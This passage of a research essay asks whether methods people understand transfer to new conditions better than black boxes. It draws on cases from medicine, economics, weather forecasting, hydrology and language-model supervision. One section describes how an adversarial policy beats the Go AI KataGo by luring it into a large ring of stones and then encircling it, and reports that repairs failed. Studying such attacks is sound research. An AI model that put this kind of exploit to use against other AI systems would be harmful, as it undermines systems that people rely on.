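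MYCIN could be dangerous outside the infections it was built for. John McCarthy's *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984) describes the program's response to a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines. It recommended two weeks of an antibiotic and nothing else. The antibiotic would probably have killed the bacteria, but the patient would have died of diarrhoea long before the course was over. MYCIN's rules covered only how to attack bacteria. Keeping the patient alive in the meantime was left to the doctor. No one came to harm, because hospitals never adopted the program for routine care.

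McCarthy could predict this kind of failure because he knew what the rules left out. MYCIN performed badly on the new case, but anyone who had studied the program could have predicted its performance with little error. Rule-based programs get harder to predict as they grow. XCON, which the Digital Equipment Corporation used to configure customers' computers, grew to thousands of rules, and its maintainers struggled to tell how changing one would affect the rest.

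### Unexplained methods that held

Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but nobody could say how it worked until 1971, when John Vane showed that it stops the body from making prostaglandins, substances involved in pain and fever. In those decades, doctors gave it to a wide range of patients in many countries, and it kept relieving both. That record was a good basis for predicting its effects, at least in patients like those who had already taken it.

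Around 1980, American studies linked aspirin to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal disease of the liver and brain, in children recovering from flu or chickenpox. Nobody had predicted this from experience with the drug or from Vane's explanation, which was by then almost ten years old. The disease was too rare for individual doctors to notice the connection, and an explanation of how a drug relieves pain does not cover everything else the drug does.

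A laboratory experiment in Lille, France, more directly studied improvement without understanding. Students tried to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible by moving four weights along its spokes. They worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five tries, and all but the first in each chain could see the previous student's last two settings and speeds. The average speed on the final try rose from 123.6 metres an hour for the first students to 145.7 for the fifth, out of a possible maximum of about 154.

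Each student then predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs. The first students averaged 4.6 correct out of 10, and the last averaged 4.5. Although the wheels had improved a great deal, the last students were no better than the first at predicting how unfamiliar wheels would perform.

Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues in Lyon disputed this in *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture* (2021). They repeated part of the experiment and found that understanding rose as the wheels improved. One of the Lyon researchers explains the disagreement in *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*. The Lille test let students answer that two wheels did not differ, which was always wrong. Students who assumed that each kind of answer was about equally common would have lost a third of the marks. The Lyon group removed the option and used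 longer tests.

Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) ran a third version with 90 people in Gothenburg, reported in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*. They also removed the "no difference" option, yet wheel speed still did not track test scores, though it did track the quality of participants' written theories. Högberg and colleagues thought the test was at fault, because participants had practised building wheels but were tested on comparing them. An outside critic, the anthropologist Olivier Morin, had made a related point in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, saying that people do not tinker at random and that the Lille students had avoided changes that would obviously slow the wheel.

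The Lyon group's reply is relevant here mainly for its notion of technical reasoning, which Högberg and colleagues summarise as the ability to reason about the physical properties of objects and to transfer what one learns from one situation to another. If people improve wheels by such reasoning, they should do better than blind copiers when the track or the wheel changes. The Lille and Gothenburg experiments didn't test this, because each participant worked with the same wheel on the same track throughout. Their results show that a method can improve without much understanding, but provide little evidence about whether it would hold in new conditions.

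Maxime Derex, who led the Lille experiment, has since run a version with Saral and Ibáñez de Aldecoa that comes closer to separating the two. *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution* describes two computer experiments, for which they recruited 900 people in total. Some participants adjusted the weights of a simulated wheel. Others moved four unlabelled sliders that obeyed the same physics. For a third group, each combination of slider positions had a randomly assigned payoff, so there was no underlying rule to understand.

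Even in the random version, payoffs rose by about 1.3 pence with each successive person in the chain in the first experiment. Participants earned more when the sliders obeyed the physics, by about 11 pence in the first experiment and 4 in the second. Part of the larger gap came from a lucky habit of placing all four sliders at the same distance. The second experiment removed the benefit of this habit. Knowing that the task involved a wheel gave no further advantage.

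In the random version, knowing that one setting was good did not help participants predict any other setting's payoff. If the researchers had redrawn the payoffs, the best setting a chain had found would have been worth no more on average than a guess. Participants whose sliders obeyed the physics could have learned something that still applied when the goal or track changed. A record of success can therefore look the same whether or not there was anything to learn that would apply elsewhere.

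### Unexplained methods that failed

For thousands of years, people in Mexico and Central America have cooked maize in water with lime or wood ash. The alkali frees niacin, a vitamin the body otherwise gets too little of from maize. People who live on untreated maize can develop pellagra, which causes rashes, diarrhoea, dementia and eventually death. After 1492, Europeans adopted the crop but not the treatment. The physician Gaspar Casal described the disease among poor peasants in northern Spain in 1735, and it later became common in northern Italy and the American South.

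Cooks could see that the treatment loosens the hulls and makes a dough that holds together. Europeans who ground dry grain in mills needed neither effect, so they probably saw no reason to bother. They could not see that the treatment also helped prevent illness. The Europeans and Americans who fell ill ate little besides maize, whereas Mexican diets included beans and other foods, so the treatment was not the only difference.

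Nobody predicted pellagra, and experts explained it badly for more than a century. Many blamed mouldy maize, and in the United States many blamed an infection, until Joseph Goldberger's work from 1914 onwards pointed to diet. The traditional practice of cooking maize with alkali had prevented the disease for millennia without an explanation. People who adopted maize without the alkali treatment had no way of knowing that they needed it.

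A more recent failure comes from the board game Go. KataGo, a program that learned by playing against itself, easily beats the best human players, and nobody can state the method it uses to choose moves. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, although ordinary amateurs could beat this opponent.

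The attacking program wins by giving up the normal aims of Go. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring, and KataGo does not respond until it is too late to escape. Human players easily see the threat. One of the researchers, Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method and in 2023 won 14 of 15 games against a leading program without a computer's help during play. The attack also worked on other Go programs it had not been trained against.

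Researchers already knew that image classifiers make absurd mistakes on inputs designed to fool them, so it was no great surprise that KataGo had some weakness, but nobody had predicted this one. KataGo's excellent record against other opponents gave no hint of it, because neither side in those games was steering towards positions that exposed it. When an adversary can seek out the one condition where a method fails, the method's average score is a very poor guide to how it will perform.

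Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried three ways to repair the fault: training on hand-made examples of the attack, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of network. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers, which mostly used variations on the same trick. People can now predict fairly well where these programs will go wrong, but as of that study they could not prevent it.

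The human players who see the threat count how many empty points each group of stones has left, a method they can explain. This is some support for endorsed methods in unusual positions, but the same players lose to KataGo in nearly every ordinary game.

### How approval goes wrong

The theory behind the heart drugs may have been wrong, because extra beats could be a sign of a badly damaged heart rather than the cause of death. If that were the only mistake, the two groups in CAST would have died at similar rates. More patients died on the drugs, so the drugs must also have done some harm that the theory left out. Hampton, writing in the James Lind Library, says they probably tended to cause dangerous rhythms, although the CAST investigators reported that the reason for the extra deaths was unknown. Reviewers who ask only whether the intended mechanism is sound will miss harm of this kind.

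In other cases the mechanism is right but depends on an unstated condition. The review *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* attributes the CAST deaths to scarred heart muscle and poor blood supply. Only 19% of the patients had had an artery reopened with a balloon, and another 19% had undergone bypass surgery. If so, flecainide should be reasonably safe in hearts without such damage. *Narrow therapeutic index drugs* describes a comparison in which six-year survival did not differ significantly between 236 patients who took flecainide for rhythm problems that start above the lower chambers and 154 patients from a research clinic. But patients were not randomly assigned to the drug, and a comparison of this size could miss a moderate increase in deaths.

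*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors then repeated the mistake in reverse. CAST studied heart attack survivors, but guidelines later warned against flecainide in several heart conditions that the trial had not covered. A lesson from a failure can have unstated conditions, just as a method can. The copula formula was correct for a given ρ, but users had to assume that a ρ estimated while house prices were rising would still apply when they fell. MYCIN's advice on antibiotics also depended on an unstated condition, that the patient would live long enough to benefit. An unstated condition is easier to repair than a wrong mechanism, because once people notice it they can write it down and check for it.

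Errors that everyone shares are harder to notice because agreement looks like confirmation. Leefmann (2021), in *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias*, retells the philosopher Bennett Holman's account of how suppressing extra heartbeats became the accepted goal of treatment. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and drug companies held a conference to decide whether new drugs had to reduce deaths or only extra beats. The companies supported the chairman, who favoured the easier standard, as did most of the speakers, and used his position to prevent critical discussion. The FDA accepted that standard, although several of its members acknowledged that it could not guarantee any benefit to patients.

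Experts had disagreed. Bernard Lown, a prominent advocate of the theory that extra heartbeats can bring on sudden death, thought only a minority of patients needed them suppressed. Leefmann assumes for the sake of argument that Holman's account is correct, so the story rests largely on Holman's reconstruction. If he is right, a doctor who saw the whole profession endorsing the drugs was seeing a few judgements repeated many times.

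The Lille experiment reproduced this on a small scale. In another set of chains, students could also pass on a written theory. The wheel's speed depends on how far the weights sit from the axle and where the centre of mass lies. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, 6 received one that covered both factors, 32 received one that covered only one, and 18 received something irrelevant. Students who inherited a theory about one factor became better at predicting its effects and worse at predicting the effects of the other. These partial theories were correct, but they discouraged students from looking further.

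### When expert judgement deserves trust

Approval is only as good as the judgement of the people who give it. Daniel Kahneman documented the errors of intuitive judgement, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and other professionals whose quick decisions were often excellent. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they looked for where they disagreed and found that they largely agreed. They concluded that experts' intuitions deserve trust if the environment is regular enough to contain reliable cues and the experts have had enough practice, with good feedback, to learn them. Experts' confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right.

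Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who was admired for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He felt their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he was spreading the disease he predicted.

Doctors who prescribed encainide had a milder form of misleading feedback. They could see on a recording that the extra heartbeats had gone, but the effect on survival was much harder to see. At the rates in CAST, a doctor with 50 such patients would have expected about four deaths in ten months with the drugs and one or two without them, and would have had no untreated group for comparison. People judging mortgage securities had even less to learn from, because nationwide falls in house prices are so rare that many of them had never seen one. Go players have much better conditions for learning, because the rules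 are fixed and every game ends with a clear result.

Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, whereas endorsement as defined here requires an explanation. The telescope's engineers had never unfolded it in space, but they could rely on physics that other people had tested many times. Such evidence helps only as far as the explanation depends on it, and the step from fewer extra beats to fewer deaths had no such support. Kahneman and Klein also note that professionals are often skilled at some of their tasks and not at others, without knowing where the boundary lies. A cardiologist may be excellent at judging whether a drug will steady the heartbeat but poor at judging whether it will prolong life. Someone choosing reviewers should therefore ask whether the candidates have practised predicting how methods perform in new conditions, and whether they later learned if their predictions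 were right.

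## Do scientific models people understand transfer better than black boxes?

Individual successes and failures can't show which kind of method fails more often, but in a few fields researchers have tested both kinds under the same new conditions and scored them the same way. In economics, theories that people understand transferred more reliably than black boxes. In a set of prediction tasks from medicine and social policy, models that used only causes of the outcome did worse than models that used every available variable. Recent evidence on record-breaking heat mostly favours AI weather models over physics-based ones, although the result depends on how researchers score the forecasts. For river models, which kind transfers better depends on which conditions change.

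### What a gamble is worth

*The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2023) tests how well different methods predict certainty equivalents for new groups of people. A gamble's certainty equivalent is the guaranteed payment a person values as much as the gamble. For example, someone might value a coin toss that pays $10 or nothing as much as a guaranteed $4.

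They included two theories that economists can explain. Expected utility theory assumes that people weigh each prize by its probability, but that each extra dollar is worth a little less to them than the last. Cumulative prospect theory adds that people misjudge probabilities and treat losses differently from gains. In the version tested here, a gamble that pays z₁ with probability p, and z₂ otherwise, has the value

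w(p) · v(z₁) + (1 − w(p)) · v(z₂), where w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

A gain of z has the value z^α, and a loss of the same size has the value −z^β. The prediction is the guaranteed sum with the same value as the gamble. Economists estimate α, β, γ and δ from data. For instance, if γ is 0.6 and the other three are 1, a 10% chance gets a weight of about 21%. The theory then predicts that people will value a 10% chance of $100 at about $21, although it pays only $10 on average.

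The black boxes were a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and kernel regression, which gives the most weight to training gambles that resemble the new one. Neither has economic theory built in.

The data came from 14 papers and covered 44 subject pools (groups of participants), with between 72 and 8,906 answers each. When the researchers trained and tested each method on different answers from the same pool, both black boxes beat both theories in 38 of the 44 pools, but the margin was small. On average, prospect theory's error was 1.06 times the random forest's, and expected utility's was 1.21 times the random forest's.

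Then they trained each method on one pool and tested it on another. Some pools are harder to predict than others, because their members disagree more about the same gamble. To allow for this, the researchers defined a ratio:

normalized transfer error = (error in the new pool after training on the old pool) ÷ (lowest error any of the methods achieves when it is fitted to the new pool)

Suppose a method trained elsewhere has a root-mean-square error of $6 in the new pool, and the best method fitted to that pool has an error of $3. The normalized transfer error is the ratio of the two, which is 2. A value of 1 would mean the transferred method did as well as the best local one.

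| | Cumulative prospect theory | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Average error within a pool, relative to the forest | 1.06 | 1 |
| Normalized transfer error, 5th percentile | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Normalized transfer error, 95th percentile | 2.62 | 6.42 |

The forest's best transfers were as good as prospect theory's, but its worst were much worse, so prospect theory's errors varied less. When both were tested on the same pair of pools, the forest's error was sometimes far higher than prospect theory's and rarely far lower. Estimates of the median error also favored prospect theory.

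These percentiles can also serve as forecasts. Suppose the 44 pools and one new pool are all random draws from the same population of pools. Of all the ways to choose one of the 45 for training and another for testing, 43 in 45 leave the new pool out. A transfer to the new pool therefore has at least a 0.95 × 43/45 chance, or about 91%, of an error no higher than the observed 95th percentile. The same reasoning applies to the 5th percentile, so the error falls between the two at least 81% of the time. Because this forecast relies entirely on the track record, people can use it without understanding either method, but the forecast range is much narrower for prospect theory than for the forest.

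### When the advantage disappears

One of the 14 papers collected answers in 30 countries. Participants priced the same 27 gambles in 29 of the countries and 23 of those 27 in the other. Among these 30 pools, the ranges of raw transfer error were indistinguishable across methods. Normalized transfer error still differed somewhat, but prospect theory and the random forest were closer than before.

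This suggests that the theories help with only one of two kinds of distribution shift. In covariate shift, the inputs change, as when a new pool of people prices different gambles. In model shift, the same inputs lead to different outcomes, as when people in another country price the same gamble differently.

Andrews and colleagues illustrate this with two models, expected utility and a decision tree, trained only on the fact that people value a coin toss for $10 at $3. In a second pool, people value the same toss at $4. Both models predict $3 and miss by $1. In a third pool, the gamble pays $20 with a probability of 10% and $10 otherwise, and people value it at $11. Expected utility predicts just under $11, but the tree predicts $3, the only value in its training data, even though this gamble always pays at least $10.

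Avoiding that mistake takes very little psychology. Both theories imply that a gamble is worth at least its smallest prize and at most its largest, which rules out $3. The study does not separate the effect of such basic constraints from that of the theories' more specific claims about people. If the constraints account for most of the theories' advantage in transfer, a black box with one extra rule might transfer nearly as well as prospect theory.

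The forest's worst transfers came from training on any one of three pools in which every gamble had the same two prizes and only the probabilities varied. In these transfers, its error averaged 5.47 times that of prospect theory, compared with 1.43 times in all others. They make up 129 of the 1,892 possible transfers, or about 7%, so they may explain much of the difference at the 95th percentile. Training on three pools at a time instead of one also narrowed the gap between the theories and the black boxes.

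A user could see this danger by looking at the training gambles, without knowing how the forest works. Andrews and colleagues predicted the ratio between the two methods' errors from the gambles in the training and test pools, without using anyone's answers. Their predictions had 70% less squared error than always guessing the same ratio. Knowing what a black box was trained on can therefore help predict when it will fail.

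### Restricting a model to causes

If causes keep their effects when the surroundings change, a model that relies only on causes should lose less accuracy in a new setting. Nastl and Hardt tested this in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024) on 16 tasks, such as predicting who has diabetes, who is unemployed and which patients will die in hospital. They split each dataset along a natural division in the population, such as race for diabetes, then trained models on one part and tested them on the other.

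The researchers sorted the variables, or features, using published research, government sources and advice from a medical practitioner. A feature counted as causal only if it almost certainly affected the outcome and the outcome was unlikely to affect it. For diabetes, the causal features were education, past smoking, sex and marital status. A wider set of "arguably causal" features added those with plausible or two-way effects, such as obesity, since diabetes treatment can lead to weight gain. They trained about 42,000 models for the main comparison.

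| Result | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| Using all features gave the best accuracy in both old and new conditions, within the margin of error | 16 of 16 |
| Models with all features lost significantly less accuracy in the move than models with only causal ones | 7 of 16 |
| Models with all features and models with arguably causal ones lost about the same amount | 15 of 16 |
| Models with only causal features mostly predicted the commonest outcome for everyone | 7 of 16 |
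| Adding effects of the outcome to the causal features improved accuracy in new conditions | 5 of 5 |

The last row is surprising because a feature caused by the outcome is a typical example of one that should not transfer well. High blood pressure, for instance, is partly a result of diabetes. Models given only such features did extremely badly in new conditions in two of the five tasks, yet the features still helped when the models also had the causal ones.

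The strict causal lists put their models at a large disadvantage. For hospital deaths, Nastl and Hardt counted only 5 of 7,491 features as causal. This was the only task where the causal model lost less accuracy than the full one, and it did so by predicting the same outcome for every patient, which made it useless. The wider lists provide a fairer test, with 1,445 features for hospital deaths, but they didn't beat the full set on any task either, and neither did several training methods designed to find causal relations automatically.

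In the theory behind causal prediction, a model that uses all the direct causes of an outcome has the smallest possible worst-case error, if the causal mechanism stays fixed while everything else may change by any amount. This doesn't guarantee high accuracy in ordinary conditions, since a mild shift may be far from the worst case. In Nastl and Hardt's simulations, causal features did better only under a strong shift. They also suggest that causal methods may yet prove useful for predicting pneumonia deaths outside hospital, the problem behind the asthma rule.

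One task was an exception to the general pattern, but it doesn't support causal models. Predictions of whether a student would answer a question correctly became more accurate in new conditions when one feature was dropped. That feature was the skill the question tested, such as rounding, which clearly affects whether a student gets it right.

### Were they the right causes?

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, replied that the chosen features had not behaved like stable causes. They looked at three datasets with especially large gaps between the causal and full models. Many of the features labelled causal, including place of birth and race in the income data, had the relations to the outcome that changed most between the old and new conditions. Many of the other features had relations that hardly changed, so it is unsurprising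 that the full model did better. Machlanski and colleagues argue that either the labels were wrong or unmeasured causes were distorting the relations.

The reply includes a small simulation in which the outcome is

y = ax + s(b·r) + noise

Here x is the causal feature, r is a list of other features, and s sets the direction and strength of their relation to the outcome. In training s is 1. In testing it is either 1 or −1, which reverses the relation. Let the noise have a variance of 1 and let V be the variance that b·r adds in training. If all the features are independent with an average of zero, and training data are plentiful, the average squared errors are these:

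| Value of s in the new conditions | All features | Causal feature only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 1 | 1 + V |
| −1 (reversed) | 1 + 4V | 1 + V |
| Any value | 1 + (1 − s)²V | 1 + s²V |

Machlanski and colleagues tested only the first two cases, but the third follows from their equation. Under that equation, the extra features help whenever s is above ½, meaning that their relation to the outcome keeps more than half its original strength. This condition is easy to meet, which may explain why using all the features works so often. Oddly, though, the supposedly non-causal features enter the equation that produces the outcome in the simulation. The simulation therefore shows the danger of unstable relations but provides little evidence about non-causal ones.

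The reply is a reasonable defence of the theory, but it weakens the practical case for approval. Nastl and Hardt chose their features much as conscientious reviewers would, from published evidence and expert advice, and often picked unstable ones. Reviewers could first check whether a feature relates to the outcome in the same way in several places. But they would then be selecting features partly by results, and the check would cover only the kinds of change that those places included.

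The economic and causal studies may also differ in how well the training data covered the new cases. If moving to new conditions changes only how common each kind of person is, and people with the same features still have the same outcomes, the most accurate rule in the old conditions is also the most accurate in the new ones. A flexible model can learn that rule if its training data include enough people of every kind. The forest trained on gambles with a single pair of prizes had no data on other prizes, so a theory could help predict choices there.

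### Record-breaking weather

Physics-based forecasting uses equations for the movement and heating of air to calculate future weather from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. AI weather models learn from decades of past weather how one state tends to follow another. The AI models now often have smaller average errors than physics-based ones, but record-breaking weather looks like a hard test for them because it goes beyond earlier observations for that place and time of year, while the laws of physics still apply.

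The first systematic results fitted this reasoning. In a global study, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that, compared with physics-based models, AI models underestimated how often record temperatures and winds occurred and how extreme they were. The problem was worst for heat.

Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, examined how much such findings depend on scoring. They compared three AI models with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). All four made forecasts for 2022, between one and ten days ahead. The published rates for record heat over land work out as follows:

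| For every 100 heat records that occurred | Caught | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics) | 53 | 47 | 99 |
| GraphCast (AI) | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Aurora (AI) | 27 | 73 | 11 |
| Pangu-Weather (AI) | 18 | 82 | 18 |

HRES caught the most records but also raised by far the most false alarms. Zhang and colleagues had scored forecasts only for cases where a record occurred, which leaves out false alarms. Biegert and colleagues also found that HRES was generally best on that score. HRES did considerably worse than all three AI models at longer lead times on a second score, which can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a comparable miss. HRES had no consistent lead on a third score, which corrects each model's systematic errors before measuring how much information its forecasts contain.

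None of these scores is right for every user. Based on the figures in the table, HRES is a better choice than GraphCast or Aurora if a missed heat record is more than about three times as bad for the user as a false alarm. That might well be true for a hospital preparing for a heatwave.

The AI models' misses are partly due to how they are trained. Many are trained to minimise squared error, which rewards predicting the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's high will be either 36°C or 42°C, with equal probability, and the record is 40°C. Forecasting 39°C minimises the expected squared error, so the model predicts no record even if it has correctly learned that the chance of one is 50%. HRES simulates one possible course of the weather, which could include either temperature. People can anticipate this fault from the training objective even if they can't follow the network's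 calculations, which is roughly what the LessWrong reader who doubted Ought's contrast would have expected.

The earlier paper *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) used the third kind of score on forecasts of pressure, temperature, wind and rain. AI models were the most informative in most settings, including at record-breaking thresholds. But the score corrects each model with the same observations it then uses for testing, so it measures how useful a forecast could be after an ideal correction, which nobody has when the forecast comes out. Someone using an uncorrected model in new conditions would still face the errors that the score removes.

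### Forecasts that give probabilities

Comparing a single physical simulation with an average is awkward, so forecasters can compare ensembles instead. An ensemble is a set of forecasts for the same moment, usually about 50, whose spread shows how uncertain the outcome is. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two AI ensembles, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, with the ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. It examines heat over land throughout 2022 and counts as a record any temperature above the 1979–2017 maximum for that place, month and hour. It also tests a version of the physics ensemble with a standard statistical correction, which adjusts the ensemble's average and spread using forecasts from 2018 and 2019.

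| Forecasts of heat records | Physics | Corrected physics | WeatherGen | WeatherNext 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |
| Improvement in Brier score over uncorrected physics, three days ahead | n/a | 14% | 21% | 24% |
| Records observed for each record forecast, three days ahead | 1.48 | 0.72 | about 0.95 | 0.97 |

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability of an event and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. By this measure, both AI ensembles beat both versions of the physics ensemble. The bottom row shows how well the stated probabilities matched how often records occurred. Records were 48% more common than the uncorrected physics ensemble predicted. The corrected version overestimated how common they were, while the AI ensembles were close to right.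 In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature was higher than any member of the physics ensemble had predicted, even in the forecast made 12 hours earlier. The AI ensembles, particularly WeatherGen, gave substantial probability to temperatures near the one that occurred.

The ranking depends on what counts as the true temperature. Forecasters usually take this from a gridded estimate of past weather. Two such estimates contained about 796,000 and 623,000 record-breaking cases for 2022, but shared only about 317,000. The AI ensembles did clearly better than the physics-based forecasts on the first estimate, which resembles the data developers used for the AI models' final training. Results on the second were mixed, so Wessel and colleagues also used thermometer readings from 5,778 weather stations. The AI ensembles did better again, but by a smaller margin at three days ahead, where WeatherNext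 2 improved the Brier score for records by 10% and WeatherGen improved it by 7%. About half of the station records were still hotter than every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based forecasts.

This is good evidence that the best AI models forecast record heat at least as well as the physics-based ensemble of 2022, but weaker evidence that they can extrapolate. That is because a temperature that breaks the record in one town may be normal in another, and a model trained on the whole globe can learn from both. Wessel and colleagues accept that AI models may still have trouble beyond their training data. Their study covers one variable in one year, and the ECMWF has since increased the resolution of its ensemble.

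A model can be better at predicting one part of an extreme event and worse at another. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, compared AI ensembles with the ECMWF's physics-based ensemble in predicting where tropical cyclones would go. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, gave a higher probability to the storm's actual positions than the ECMWF ensemble did in about 90% of the 41 storms they scored from 2025. But FGN and GenCast, the model behind WeatherGen, both underestimated peak winds, and the ECMWF ensemble was closer to the reference data.

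The likely cause is again the training data. Both AI models learned mostly from a reconstruction of past weather in which cyclone winds are too weak. Developers later trained them on data with stronger winds, but Chalumeau and colleagues found that the predicted wind strengths stayed close to those in the reconstruction.

### Rivers without gauges and rivers in a warmer climate

Hydrologists often need to predict the flow of rivers that nobody has measured. Kratzert and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Improved Predictions in Ungauged Basins*, trained a black-box neural network on some American river basins and tested it on others. Across 531 basins its median score was 0.69, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting a river's average flow. A standard process-based model, which calculates how water moves through soil into streams, scored 0.64, even though the researchers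 had fitted it to past records from each river.

*Assessing the Physical Realism of Deep Learning Hydrologic Model Projections Under Climate Change* (Wi and Steinschneider, 2022) simulated warming in 15 Californian watersheds. Three process-based models predicted that a smaller share of rain and snow would reach the rivers, because more would evaporate, but a neural network predicted a larger share in some watersheds. Their 2024 study of 212 watersheds around the Great Lakes found an error in the other direction. With a realistic estimate of how much water warmer air can take up, the process-based models predicted that average flow would fall by 6–9%, while a network predicted a fall of about 20%. A network with built-in limits on evaporation and a requirement to conserve water behaved more like the process-based models.

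Nobody has measured these rivers in the warmer climate, so the conclusion about the networks depends on what hydrologists know about evaporation. That knowledge is well tested, and it would be strange for warmer air to increase the share of rain that a river carries. Still, the comparison shows only that the networks disagree with models people understand, which is weaker evidence than a forecast that turned out wrong.

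### Understanding, simplicity and tuning

How well they fit the data also did much to shape the understood models in these comparisons. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed prospect theory because expected utility did not fit people's choices well enough. Liang (2025) explains in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* that allowing for misjudged probabilities and treating losses differently from gains improved the predictions. Economists then estimated the theory's four numbers from data and tried several formulas for how people weight probabilities. Physics-based weather models contain approximations for clouds and other processes too small to calculate directly, and their developers adjust these partly by checking them against observations. River models are similar. People can explain the main structure of all these models, but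 developers kept some of the details because they worked.

Most AI weather models also depend on physics-based systems. They are trained on reconstructions of past weather made with these systems, and they start each forecast from a physics-based estimate of the atmosphere. So when an AI ensemble beats the ECMWF's, we learn little about how well AI would forecast without any physics.

Simplicity is harder to separate from understanding. Liang notes that economists usually begin with a small set of possible rules whose structure they can interpret, while machine learning methods search a large set that can fit almost anything. The theories in the gambling study therefore had the advantages of both a small set and an interpretable structure, and the bounds from learning theory suggest that a small set can help whether or not anyone understands the rules in it. Andrews and colleagues also measured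 how much larger a method's error was after training elsewhere than after training on the new pool. The upper end of the range they found was mostly higher for methods that had to estimate more values, although one version of prospect theory with two estimated values did better than expected utility with one.

But simplicity can't be the whole explanation. The decision tree that always predicts $3 is simpler than expected utility, and it failed on the new gamble because it didn't represent how one gamble relates to another. Prospect theory is also flexible enough that, with suitable values for its four numbers, it can closely match many possible patterns in how people price two-prize gambles. Transfer seems to depend on a structure that connects familiar cases to unfamiliar ones, and people can build that into a model only if they know something true about the subject.

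Meteorologists can explain the equations in a physics-based weather model, but the model is so large that they need a supercomputer to find out what it predicts. Its mixed record against AI could mean that understanding adds little accuracy when training data are plentiful, or that nobody understands the whole model well enough for it to be a fair example of a model people understand. None of these studies can separate the two explanations, because none compared models people understand with black boxes of similar size, flexibility and amount of tuning.

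## Do language models generalize better when approved reasoning steps are rewarded?

Language models allow a cleaner comparison than economics or weather forecasting, because researchers can train the same network twice and change only whether they reward its steps or its answers. Rewarding approved steps has clearly improved models' written reasoning, but there is less evidence that it helps in new conditions. One experiment found a gain on fresh exam questions, while an earlier one found none on harder problems. In two other studies, models trained to copy sound work handled new conditions less well than the comparison models.

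### Scoring answers and scoring steps

Several of these experiments use a reward model, a second language model trained to score the first one's solutions. An answer-level reward model is trained on whether each solution reached the right answer, while a step-level reward model is trained on judgements of the individual steps.

Uesato and colleagues give an example in which the two kinds of label differ. The problem asks how many face masks Tyrion uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. A model correctly worked out that he uses six masks a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and doubled the six to get 12, which is the right answer. The labels for this solution would be:

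| Line of the solution | Answer-level label | Step-level label |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day | Correct | Correct |
| "2 days in a day", so 6 × 2 = 12 | Correct | Incorrect |
| Final answer: 12 | Correct | Incorrect |

Each step-level label covers everything up to that point. People mark the first major mistake, and every line from there on counts as incorrect, so the last line gets a bad label.

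The garbled line could come from a model that multiplies by the number of days in the question but words it badly, or from one that always doubles. Both answer 12 here, but if the question asked about five days, the first would correctly answer 30 and the second would still answer 12. This risk is visible only in the working, as it is with the struck-out sixes in 16/64.

Developers can use a reward model to choose the best of many solutions, which leaves the model that wrote them unchanged, or they can train that model to earn higher scores. Lightman and colleagues only used reward models to choose solutions. Their step-level model estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these estimates to score the solution. A solution with steps rated 0.95, 0.2 and 0.9 therefore scores 0.17, so one bad step can give a low score to a solution that ends in the right answer.

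### Better reasoning but similar answers

Uesato and colleagues tested a model with 70 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. The model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model picked one. The researchers counted wrong answers separately from right answers that had at least one faulty step. They also tested the models on pre-algebra problems from MATH, a harder set that none of the models had trained on.

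| How the model learned, and how its solution was picked | Wrong answers, GSM8K | Faulty step despite right answer, GSM8K | Wrong answers, MATH pre-algebra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers, majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% | 65.7% |
| Imitation, majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% | 67.6% |
| Imitation, answer-level reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% | 65.4% |
| Imitation, step-level reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% | 67.7% |

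Imitation here means training the model to reproduce solutions that people wrote. Uesato and colleagues class it as process supervision, because the model learns from every line. On GSM8K, imitation led to about the same number of wrong answers as rewarding right answers did, but fewer faulty steps. The figures for faulty steps are rough, because raters often disagreed. The 19.8% figure would fall to 7.9% if a step counted as faulty only when both raters objected, and rise to 31.7% if one objection was enough.

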